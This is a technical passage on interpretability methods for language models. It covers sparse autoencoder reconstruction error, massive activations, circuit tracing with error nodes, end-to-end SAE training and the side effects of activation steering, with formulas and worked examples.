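### Massive activations

Variance explained is misleading partly because transformers produce massive activations, which are enormous values in a handful of residual stream entries at a few token positions, often the first. They occur alongside attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of the weight from attention heads. Massive activations are so large that most of the variation among a model's activations lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan found that PC1 accounts for about 70% of the variance in the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

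An SAE trained to minimise squared error will prioritise reconstructing this direction. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features point partly along PC1, leaving hardly any for the rest of the activation. On ordinary tokens, the number falls to one to three in GPT-2 and Pythia, but only to about 27 in Qwen.

Delisle and Tan's remedy is to keep PC1 out of the SAE. Let $\mu$ be the average activation and $v$ a vector of length one along PC1. They split $h - \mu$ into the part along $v$ and the remainder, train the SAE on the remainder, and put the first part back untouched:

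$$\hat{h} = \mu + v v^\top (h - \mu) + \mathrm{SAE}\big((I - v v^\top)(h - \mu)\big)$$

The damage from splicing in the reconstruction fell by 44% in Qwen, from 0.115 to 0.065 nats. It fell by only 0.6% to 10.6% in the other eight models, so massive activations explain a large part of the damage in Qwen but a small part elsewhere. The comparison slightly favours the new version because it passes on one extra number per token. When Qwen's SAE used 63 features instead of 64 to offset this, it still kept 99.4% of the improvement in reconstruction outside PC1.

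Separating out a single direction may not be enough. *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* gives Gemma-2-2B's SAE a separate path for 24 directions, which turn out to be mostly the top principal components and the entries with outlying values. Removing what this path carries multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, which suggests that a model can depend heavily on a few directions that sparse features represent poorly.

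PC1 also explains how an SAE can have an excellent score and a large error. Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance, and let $U$ be the fraction of variance that the reconstruction leaves unexplained. This fraction splits into two parts:

$$U = w\,U_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w)\,U_{\text{rest}}$$

SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and $U_{\text{rest}} \approx U/(1-w)$. For Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and $U$ is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance overall but leaves 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. Keeping PC1 out of the SAE reduced that 33% to 22%.

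### Loss recovered

Many papers give the effect of a splice as "loss recovered" instead of the splice cost. This compares the spliced model with one in which the activation has been replaced by zeros, a procedure called zero ablation. If $L_0$ is the loss after zero ablation, then

$$R = \frac{L_0 - L_{\text{splice}}}{L_0 - L_{\text{host}}} = 1 - \frac{\Delta}{L_0 - L_{\text{host}}}$$

Setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks a language model, so the denominator is very large and almost any reconstruction gets a high score. GPT-2's loss in the table is 3.958. If zero ablation raised it to 12, an assumed but plausible figure, a splice cost of 0.081 would give

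$$R = 1 - \frac{0.081}{12 - 3.958} = 99.0\%$$

The same splice raises perplexity by 8.4%. A splice that increased the loss by 0.4 nats would raise perplexity by 49% and still score 95%. Using 12 as the baseline loss makes little difference here. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, and with that as the baseline the score is 98.8%.

Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, and its loss recovered was 98.2%. They put that number in a footnote because they thought it flattering. In the main text, they reported that training a model from scratch to the same loss as GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so an increase that is tiny compared with the one from zero ablation can cancel the gains from most of a training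 run's compute.

Researchers still cite high loss recovered as evidence that a splice is harmless. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), a study of how language models represent safety and language identity, treats it as confirmation that reconstructions "preserve the model's predictive behavior across all layers". High loss recovered can't confirm this unless the paper also reports how much the splice raises the loss.

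Even a splice cost of zero wouldn't show that the model is unchanged. Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the host gives that token a probability of 40% and puts most of the rest on one alternative, while the spliced model also gives it 40% but prefers a different alternative. The loss is identical, but the two models would often write different things. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence picks up the difference because it compares the probabilities of every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

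$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

where $p$ is the host's prediction and $q$ the spliced model's. It is zero only if the two predictions are the same.

Splicing in an SAE's reconstruction can also lower a model's loss. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for interpreting vision models, reports this for some layers of CLIP and DINO, two networks that process images. The reconstruction may have removed noise from the activations. Whatever the reason, the spliced models did better at their task, so they no longer behaved like the models under study.

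### Are SAE errors worse than random errors?

How much a reconstruction error disturbs the model depends on the error's direction as well as its size, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. In 2024 Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and compared the effect with that of moving the original activations the same distance in a random direction. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random moves did, depending on the layer.

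Gurnee called the errors pathological, a worrying result for anyone who splices reconstructions into a network. SAE training reduces the distance between an activation and its reconstruction, but this might not reduce the disturbance to the network if the remaining errors fall in especially harmful directions.

However, the result depends on how the random directions are chosen. Gurnee's were isotropic, so every direction in the space was equally likely. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. An isotropic error spreads over all of them, including many that the model barely uses, so it may be unusually mild.

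Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used a different kind of random direction. They drew a random activation $x$ from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved the original activation $h$ towards it, along $x - h$. GPT-2 was much less sensitive to isotropic directions than to these, and they concluded that isotropic directions make a poor baseline. They did not test any SAE errors, although their post is sometimes cited as having removed the gap that Gurnee found. Their own baseline is also flawed, because $x - h$ contains $-h$, so part of the movement shrinks the original activation, which is itself disruptive.

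Heimersheim corrected the flaw a few months later in a paper with Daniel Lee. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, took the difference between two activations, neither of which was the original:

$$h' = h + \epsilon\, \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert}$$

In one version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ were drawn at random from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. In the other, they were real activations from elsewhere in a sample of two million tokens. The two versions had nearly the same effect on the model.

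Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. SAE reconstructions again shifted the predictions far more than isotropic errors of equal size did, but most of the gap disappeared when they compared the SAEs with the new baselines. At layer 6, the average effects of the SAE and the baseline were nearly equal for SAEs of various sparsity. The match was looser at other layers, and Lee reports in a longer write-up (2024) that the SAE's effect was sometimes above the baseline and sometimes below it. Lee and Heimersheim couldn't explain the differences between layers. They also studied only GPT-2 small and mostly compared averages, which can hide very harmful errors on a minority of tokens.

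The disturbance Gurnee measured is real, but I think it is about what one should expect from an error of that size in directions the model uses. This is more encouraging for SAE training than the original result because it suggests that smaller errors will disturb the model less. Gao and colleagues had found the same thing by enlarging an SAE without changing the number of active features. The KL divergence fell smoothly along with the squared error.

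### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined the error vector, $e = h - \hat{h}$. Using SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activations, they fitted a linear probe to predict the error's squared length from the original activation. Their headline figure is that a probe can predict over 90% of the variation in the error's size, though results for individual SAEs range from 70% to 95%. A researcher could therefore use such a probe to estimate from a copied activation how large an error a splice would introduce at that token, without performing the splice.

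They next tried to predict the whole error vector with a linear map, $e \approx Bh + c$. The map predicted about half of the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The SAEs must be missing some directions fairly consistently, because making every activation a little too short would not explain this result. The reconstructions in their Gemma SAEs were about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the SAEs only shortened activations, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. They found a similarity of about 0.5.

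Some of the predictable error probably consists of features that the SAE has not learned yet, and a larger SAE would learn more of them. But as the SAEs got wider with the same number of active features, the unpredictable error stayed about the same size in the middle layers of the Gemma models. Engels and colleagues also trained a new SAE on each part of the error. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left more of the variance unexplained (59% against 54%), and its features were harder to interpret. A slower, more careful method of choosing the active features hardly reduced the unpredictable part. If this pattern holds for still larger SAEs, adding features will not bring the error to zero.

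Both parts of the error disrupt the host model. When Engels and colleagues restored one part at a time in Gemma 2 9B, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the part restored. Restoring both parts recovers the original activation, which is the idea behind error terms. Other methods retrain the SAE or the host model so that the error is less disruptive.

### Performance on tasks

Loss averages over every token of ordinary text, most of which has little to do with whether a model can solve a problem. Splicing in the reconstruction could therefore raise loss only slightly but seriously impair the model's ability to do a task, or raise loss a lot with little effect on the task. Researchers have published far fewer measurements of task performance under splicing than of loss.

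The clearest example comes from *Line of Sight* (2025), which spliced SAEs into a language model that also processes images and tested it on three sets of questions about pictures. Replacing the activations at the image tokens lowered accuracy only slightly. When the splice also covered the text tokens, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model no longer gave coherent answers. Loss recovered for these SAEs was comparable to published figures for text-only models, so that score alone would have given a researcher no reason to expect the failure.

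*Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for pairs of models that send each other internal vectors instead of text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the receiving model got 59.1% right with the original vectors and between 57.5% and 59.7% with SAE reconstructions. Scores fell more on programming tasks. Each setting was run only once, and the best mathematics score came from the sparsest reconstruction, with only four active features, which suggests that the differences in mathematics scores are mostly chance. Because the vectors served as messages to another model, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if the later layers of a single model had to work from reconstructions.

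A probe trained on the reconstruction also cannot replace a test of the spliced model. Even if the probe easily detects a property in the rebuilt activations, the model's later layers may be unable to use that information, because their weights are fixed and fit the original activations. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) designs SAEs to keep such information readable, but states that the guarantee covers only readouts newly fitted to the reconstruction.

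### Good reconstructions and true features

An SAE with a very low splice cost could still have features that wrongly describe what the host computes. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with artificial data built from known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. On activations from real models, SAEs with partly random features did almost as well as fully trained ones on several standard tests. For example, their features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained SAEs.

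Splicing by itself can produce a false finding. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's features by how much the spliced model's loss rose when they removed each one. They then looked for the same features in a second SAE that differed only in its random starting point. Of the 50 most important features, 47 had no counterpart, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. One would expect the features that matter most to the model to be the easiest to find twice.

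Massive activations were again responsible. Several features can jointly reconstruct PC1, each pointing partly along it and partly in other directions, with these off-PC1 components cancelling out. Endless combinations can do this, and each training run produces a different one. Removing a single feature leaves the others' off-PC1 components uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan got nearly the whole effect by removing only each feature's off-PC1 component and leaving PC1 intact. The features had looked important because of how the SAE reconstructed the activation, and the original GPT-2 has no such cancellation to disrupt. Leaving out the roughly 2% of features that point partly along PC1 gave a ranking in which 77.5% of the top 50 also appeared in other runs. The top 50's average effect on the loss was about a seventh of what it had been in the first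 ranking.

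## Adding back the reconstruction error, or training to reduce its effect

A spliced-in SAE disturbs the host model only through its reconstruction error, so adding the error back removes the disturbance. Researchers can still edit the features, starting from the host's own activations. But part of the host's computation then passes through the error, which nobody can interpret. Other researchers leave the error out and train either the SAE or the host to make the omission less harmful.

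### The error term

Let $f_i$ be the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction. An activation is then

$$h = \hat{h} + e = \sum_i f_i v_i + b_d + e, \qquad e = h - \hat{h}$$

The error term $e$ is defined as the original activation minus the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{h}$, so a hook that returns $\hat{h} + e$ passes on the original activation however good or bad the SAE is. Apart from rounding, all later activations and outputs stay the same until the researcher edits something.

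Suppose that $h = (5, 3)$. The SAE finds feature 1, with direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 4, and feature 2, with direction $(0, 1)$ and strength 2. With no constant term, the exact sum is

$$(5, 3) = 4\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0, 1) + (1, 1)$$

where $(1, 1)$ is the error. Suppose also that the next layer adds the two numbers, subtracts 6, and replaces a negative result with zero. Its output is 2, with or without the hook. Now set feature 1 to zero and hold the error fixed:

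$$0\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0, 1) + (1, 1) = (1, 3)$$

The output falls from 2 to 0. If the researcher had left out the error term, the spliced activation would have been $(4, 2)$, which already gives an output of 0. Removing feature 1 would then not have changed the output, and the feature would have looked unimportant.

The error has to stay at the value it had before the edit. Recomputing it afterwards would give $(5, 3) - (0, 2) = (5, 1)$, and adding this to the edited reconstruction would restore $(5, 3)$ and undo the edit.

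Subtracting 4 units along $(1, 0)$ from this activation caused the fall from 2 to 0, but removing the concept that feature 1 stands for might have a different effect. The error still contains one unit along $(1, 0)$, so if the SAE underestimated the feature, some of the concept remains. If the text had not contained the concept, the error would probably have been different too, and the host may never produce $(1, 3)$ on real text. The result also doesn't show that the host uses $(1, 0)$ as a unit, since subtracting almost any large vector from an activation has some effect.

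### Circuits with error nodes

Error terms let researchers look for the features behind a behaviour without first degrading the model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for the residual stream and the attention and feed-forward outputs of every layer of Pythia-70M. The errors made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations. They then rewrote the model's activations as features plus errors, which left its output the same but made each feature and each error a separate node that they could change.

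One of their tasks was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. On the prompt "The teacher", let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when the node takes the value $a_{\text{patch}}$ that it has on "The teachers":

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a)$$

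A separate run for every node would take too long, so Marks and colleagues used gradients to estimate many effects at once. For better accuracy, they computed gradients at ten points between the two values.

The error $e$ has to stay fixed here too, or every feature would appear to have no effect. Marks and colleagues therefore treated $e$ as a constant when computing the features' gradients.

The nodes with large effects form a circuit. To test a circuit, they set every node outside it to its average value and measured how much of the model's task performance remained. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes retained most of it, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to retain half. This comparison favours the circuits because an error node is an entire vector and can contain far more information than one neuron. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced performance. However,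 removing only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated performance even with all the errors in place, so the task depended on features as well as errors.

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the features were interpretable enough to be useful. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and removed those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the share of outputs that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is better evidence for the features than an unchanged output would be, because choosing which ones to remove required interpreting them correctly.

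### From a replacement model to a local one

Anthropic's circuit tracing applies the same idea to a whole model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders instead of SAEs. A transcoder reads the input of a feed-forward part and predicts its output. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

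$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_d^{\ell' \to \ell} f_{\ell'}$$

Here $f_{\ell'}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ approximates the true feed-forward output $y_\ell$.

Replacing every feed-forward output with its approximation produces the replacement model. Attention still works as usual, but later layers receive inputs that earlier approximations have changed, so errors can accumulate. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small research model with 18 layers, using a transcoder with 10 million features. To leave out trivial predictions, they selected prompts that the host completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the host's on 50% of these prompts, which makes it a poor substitute for the host on non-trivial predictions. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

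They therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. They ran the host on the prompt and recorded the error $e_\ell = y_\ell - \hat{y}_\ell$ at every layer and token, then added these errors to the transcoder's outputs as constants. They also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws from each earlier one, and the normalisation denominators, the numbers the host divides by when it rescales the stream. With these changes, the local model's activations and outputs all match the host's on that prompt.

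The errors alone would be enough to produce the match. If layer 1 has the right input and its error is added back, layer 2 has the right input, and so on up the network. Freezing attention and normalisation serves to make the direct interactions between features linear. The total input to a feature $t$, before its threshold, is then a sum of separate contributions:

$$u_t = \sum_s a_s w_{s \to t}$$

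where $a_s$ is the strength of an earlier node and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight of its connection to $t$. The earlier nodes are features, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues draw these contributions as an attribution graph, which traces the output back towards the prompt. The public software library *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs, error nodes included, and lets users set features to other values and observe the output.

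Freezing attention leaves a gap in the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part of the computation.

### An exact match by construction

Adding back the error would produce an exact match even if the transcoder's features were useless. If its output were always zero, each error would be the host's entire feed-forward output, and adding it back would still reproduce the host perfectly. The match therefore can't be evidence that the features explain anything.

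One of Ameisen and colleagues' own examples comes close to this case. A model refused a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, even though their local model matched the host exactly.

They accept that an exact match does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanisms. They compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but differs from it further away. For example, $x^2$ and its linear approximation $6x - 9$ both equal 9 at $x = 3$, but at $x = 5$ they equal 25 and 21. Even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function that fails on other inputs.

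They reply that the explanation should be judged on other evidence, beginning with how much of the graph consists of errors. Their completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of errors. Their replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence on the output that they can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61. Transcoders trained separately for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The local models built from both kinds of transcoder match the host exactly, so comparing their outputs would not reveal the difference that these scores show.

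A graph with a low share of errors could still show the wrong steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path through seven Copenhagen features in successive layers, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at layer 1. If the host model builds up "Copenhagen" in stages, the cross-layer transcoder's simpler graph misrepresents how it does so.

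The more important evidence comes from changing the host and checking whether the graph predicted the result. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graph in turn and measured the change in later features. The rank correlation between the influence in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. This is a good result, but the test partly favoured the graph. They froze attention patterns during these edits, so the test could not detect effects that work by changing attention. They also point out that freezing attention makes direct connections almost certain to pass, because the edit then acts through the same fixed weights they used to draw the graph. The test is therefore more informative for indirect effects, in which one feature changes a second and the second changes a third.

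They ran a broader test by making the same small changes in the local model and the host, again with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), with a normalised squared error of about 0.4, where 0 is a perfect match. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did slightly worse.

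Individual cases were more encouraging. Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for numbers ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so only the last digit changed. They suppressed features by setting them to the negative of their original strength. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the output noticeably, probably because the features capture only part of a mechanism.

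So far, the interventions support the graphs over a few layers and in selected cases, but they do not show that the graphs fully explain how the host network works.

### Training the SAE on the host's output

Some uses of SAEs need the reconstruction to work without an error term, such as testing whether the features alone are enough for the host model to perform well. The usual training objective suits this poorly because it penalizes all squared error equally, whether or not later layers are sensitive to it.

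Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained the SAE on the host's predictions instead. During training, they spliced in the reconstruction, ran the rest of the host with its weights fixed, and minimised

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{p}, p) + \phi \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the KL divergence between the host's predictions with the splice, $\hat{p}$, and without it, $p$. The second term keeps the features sparse. The objective does not require the reconstruction to resemble the original activation.

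The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 small with similar splice costs. The host's own loss was 3.139 nats.

| SAE | Average number of active features | Features in use | Splice cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Splicing the end-to-end SAE into the network raised the loss by the same amount as splicing in a standard SAE with more than twice as many active features. With equal numbers of active features, the end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than 45% as much. It took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train, but giving the standard SAE more features or twice as much data did not noticeably close the gap.

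However, the end-to-end SAE moved the activations in every later layer much further from the host's than the standard SAE did. Braun and colleagues were concerned that the spliced model might reach the same predictions using transformations in the later layers that the host normally uses for something else. The splice would then have little effect on the output but a large effect on the computation researchers want to understand.

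They addressed this with the version in the last row of the table, which also penalises differences in later layers' activations:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{p}, p) + \phi \lVert f \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta}{L - \ell} \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat{h}_k - h_k \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer with the SAE, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\hat{h}_k$ and $h_k$ are the activations at layer $k$ with and without the splice. The splice still increased the host's loss only slightly, and in the last few layers the error became almost the same as with the standard SAE. This version is the better choice for studying the host's internal steps, though it still leaves some error in every layer after the splice.

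Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way to get most of the benefit. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then switched to a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens, which is 0.5% to 10% of a typical training run:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

He reset $\alpha$ for every batch to keep the two terms equal in size. On Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, this reduced the splice cost by 20% to 50%. The results usually matched or slightly beat those of full end-to-end training, in about half the time. Full training worked better for the sparsest SAE, which had 20 active features.

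Reducing the increase in loss from splicing in an SAE did not consistently make its features more useful. On SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, the additional training helped some SAEs detect concepts with individual features and separate related facts about a subject, but they became worse at removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier. Karvonen thinks the method will be most useful for circuit analysis, where reducing the effect of the reconstruction error leaves less of the computation unexplained.

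### Adapting the host to its SAE

Another approach is to keep the SAE fixed and train the host to work better with it. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* does this with LoRA adapters, which change a weight matrix $W$ to $W + BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer entries than $W$. Training adjusts only the adapters, to bring the host's predictions with the SAE spliced in closer to its original predictions.

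In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma-2-2B, adapters across the whole model did almost as well as his fine-tuning of the SAE, while adapters placed only after the SAE did much worse. A very small adapter attached to the SAE gave more than half the benefit of fine-tuning, and combining methods added little to fine-tuning alone. He concludes that standard SAEs share a simple error that several methods can correct. These corrections reduce the drop in model performance caused by splicing in the SAE, but a considerable part of the drop remains.

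Adapting the host creates a different network. If the adapters come only after the SAE, the SAE still receives the original activations, but the layers that use its features have changed. Studying how those layers use a feature then means studying the adapted model. Adapters placed before the SAE also change the activations it receives. Karvonen warns that for SAEs without a fixed number of active features, such adapters can "cheat" by changing the activations so that fewer features become active. The SAE would then look sparser because the model had changed.

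Changing the model's weights doesn't matter if a developer intends to deploy the adapted model with the SAE inside, because that combination is then the network being measured. For explaining the original model, fine-tuning the SAE gives a similar improvement without changing the model's weights.

### Information that later layers cannot use

End-to-end training fits the reconstruction to the layers that will receive it. The SAEs in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* instead preserve what newly fitted linear probes can read, where the fitting penalises large weights. Let $X$ be a matrix with one activation in each of its $n$ rows. For any list of target values $y$, the best such probe gives the predictions $K_X y$, where

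$$K_X = X(X^\top X + n\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top$$

and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training the SAE to reduce both the squared error and the difference between $K_X$ and $K_{\hat{X}}$ helps to ensure that probes fitted to the reconstruction make the same predictions as probes fitted to the original.

This can't guarantee that the host works normally. For example, rotating every activation by 90 degrees turns $(5, 3)$ into $(-3, 5)$. The rotation preserves all lengths and angles, so a new probe can learn rotated weights and make exactly the same predictions as before. But a fixed later layer that uses the first number receives $-3$ instead of 5. The training objective therefore also includes the squared error, which keeps the reconstruction close to the original coordinates.

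The SAEs in the experiments were much closer to the originals than a rotation would be, so the effect was small. In three runs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, the new objective reduced the difference in probe predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without increasing the squared error. Deshpande, who developed the method, then spliced each SAE into the unchanged host and tested it on sentences where the model has to choose between two names, which the host alone did correctly 99.66% of the time. The decoder-preserving SAEs allowed new probes to recover more from their reconstructions, but the host's accuracy with them was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with otherwise identical SAEs trained only on squared error. On ordinary text, however, the decoder-preserving SAEs changed the host's predictions slightly less, with a KL divergence 1% to 3% lower.

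## Steering, patching and ablation: side effects of deliberate changes

Some measurements have to change the host model. To learn whether the model uses the information a lens detects in an activation, a researcher has to edit that activation, as in the Dallas experiment. But an edit usually changes more than the researcher intended, and the output reflects all the changes together.

### Ways to edit an activation

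Researchers use a few standard edits, each of which replaces an activation $h$, or the contribution of a single attention head or neuron to it, with a new value.

| Edit | New value |
|---|---|
| Steering | $h + \alpha \bar{n} v$ |
| Patching | The value from the same place in another run |
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The average value over many texts |
| Resample ablation | The value from a randomly chosen text |

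In the steering formula, $v$ is a steering vector of length one, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $\bar{n}$ adjusts for the typical size of activations at that layer. To find $v$, researchers usually run the model on one set of prompts that bring out a behaviour and another set that suppress it, then subtract the average activation on the second set from the average on the first.

Patching tests whether a behaviour depends on particular activations. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to answer everything in German. They then had the original model write answers using the keys and values that the trained copy had computed from the prompt. Between 78% and 97% of the answers came out in German, depending on the learning rate used to train the copy. When the trained copy used the original model's keys and values instead, it stopped answering in German, at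 least at their usual learning rate. The German therefore came mostly from how the trained copy processed the prompt. The ability to extract records in a fixed format did not transfer this way, so it presumably depends on using the trained weights to write the answer.

### One steering vector, many behaviours

A steering vector should ideally change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how far steering falls short of this for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and the use of analogies, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

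They built a vector for each of 67 behaviours and added it at one middle layer, at every token of the prompt and the response. The 96 test prompts included vague requests, broken code and angry complaints. For each vector, they found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, over which the text stayed fluent. They then sampled four responses to each prompt at each of five evenly spaced strengths in that range, which gave about 128,000 responses per model. Another language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

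For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour $j$ as they steered behaviour $i$. If $M_{ij}$ is the average slope and $w_i$ is the width of the range of strengths, the total change in the score is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i M_{ij}$$

About 50 of the 67 vectors in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to change, but even these had many side effects. Steering one behaviour significantly changed another in 33% to 50% of pairs, so a typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

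The median change is measured from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive steering. If the response is linear, steering the unsteered model in one direction would produce about half that change. The random control was also small, with six combinations of behaviours and one random seed, and random directions can have unusually mild effects, as they did in the tests of SAE errors. The control does show that noise in the scoring can't explain the side effects.

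Some effects were much larger than the median. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards clear explanations of policy raised its score for taking the initiative by 1.09 points. A single pattern, in which responses became either more elaborate or more terse, explained about 64% of the variation in the effects. Response length itself accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

The individual numbers depend on the language model used as the judge. A second model ranked the responses it scored in nearly the same order, but when one of the researchers rated samples for 15 behaviours, the ratings met the study's target for agreement with the judge on only four. The finding that side effects are common is more reliable than the estimated size of any particular one.

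### Predicting the side effects

Cosine similarity between steering vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, although practitioners sometimes use it to compare vectors, assuming that similar directions have similar effects. The best of several refinements explained 23%. Cosine similarity predicts poorly partly because it gives the same prediction for the effect of steering one behaviour on another as for the reverse. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

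Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the two behaviours differently. Using only unsteered responses, they trained a linear map $W$ to predict an activation four or five layers after the edit from the activation at the edited layer. They also trained a linear probe $r_j$ to recognise each behaviour at the later layer. The forecast is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = \langle W v_i, r_j \rangle$$

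which estimates how the vector will look by the time it reaches the later layer, and how strongly the probe for behaviour $j$ will respond to it. They checked the tenth of side effects that the forecast ranked as largest. It correctly predicted whether steering would strengthen or weaken the behaviour in 68% to 78% of these cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

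The forecast was less useful for predicting how much each behaviour would change. Some behaviours change under almost any steering, and ranking behaviours by how much they usually change identified the largest effects more accurately than the forecast did. Researchers can use the forecast to decide which behaviours to check, but they still have to run the steered model to measure the changes.

### Looking for the least disruptive edit

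Several different edits can move an activation equally far towards a target direction, so researchers can try to choose the one that disturbs the rest of the model least. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, scale the activation $h$ and the target direction $d$ to length one. They require the edited activation $x$ to have length one as well, and to have a chosen similarity $\alpha$ to the target, so that $d^\top x = \alpha$. From all such vectors, their method, COAST, looks for the one that minimises

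$$(x - h)^\top \Sigma\, (x - h), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[h_{\text{ref}} h_{\text{ref}}^\top]$$

where $h_{\text{ref}}$ stands for activations from ordinary text. Moving along a direction in which ordinary activations tend to be large costs more, on the assumption that the model's features make heavy use of that direction. After the edit, they restore the activation's original length.

For example, let $h = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$, $d = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\alpha = 0.6$. Turning $h$ straight towards $d$, a method called Slerp, gives $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$. If changes to the third number cost 25 times as much as changes to the others, the total cost is

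$$0.6^2 + 0.12^2 + 25 \times 0.16^2 = 1.01$$

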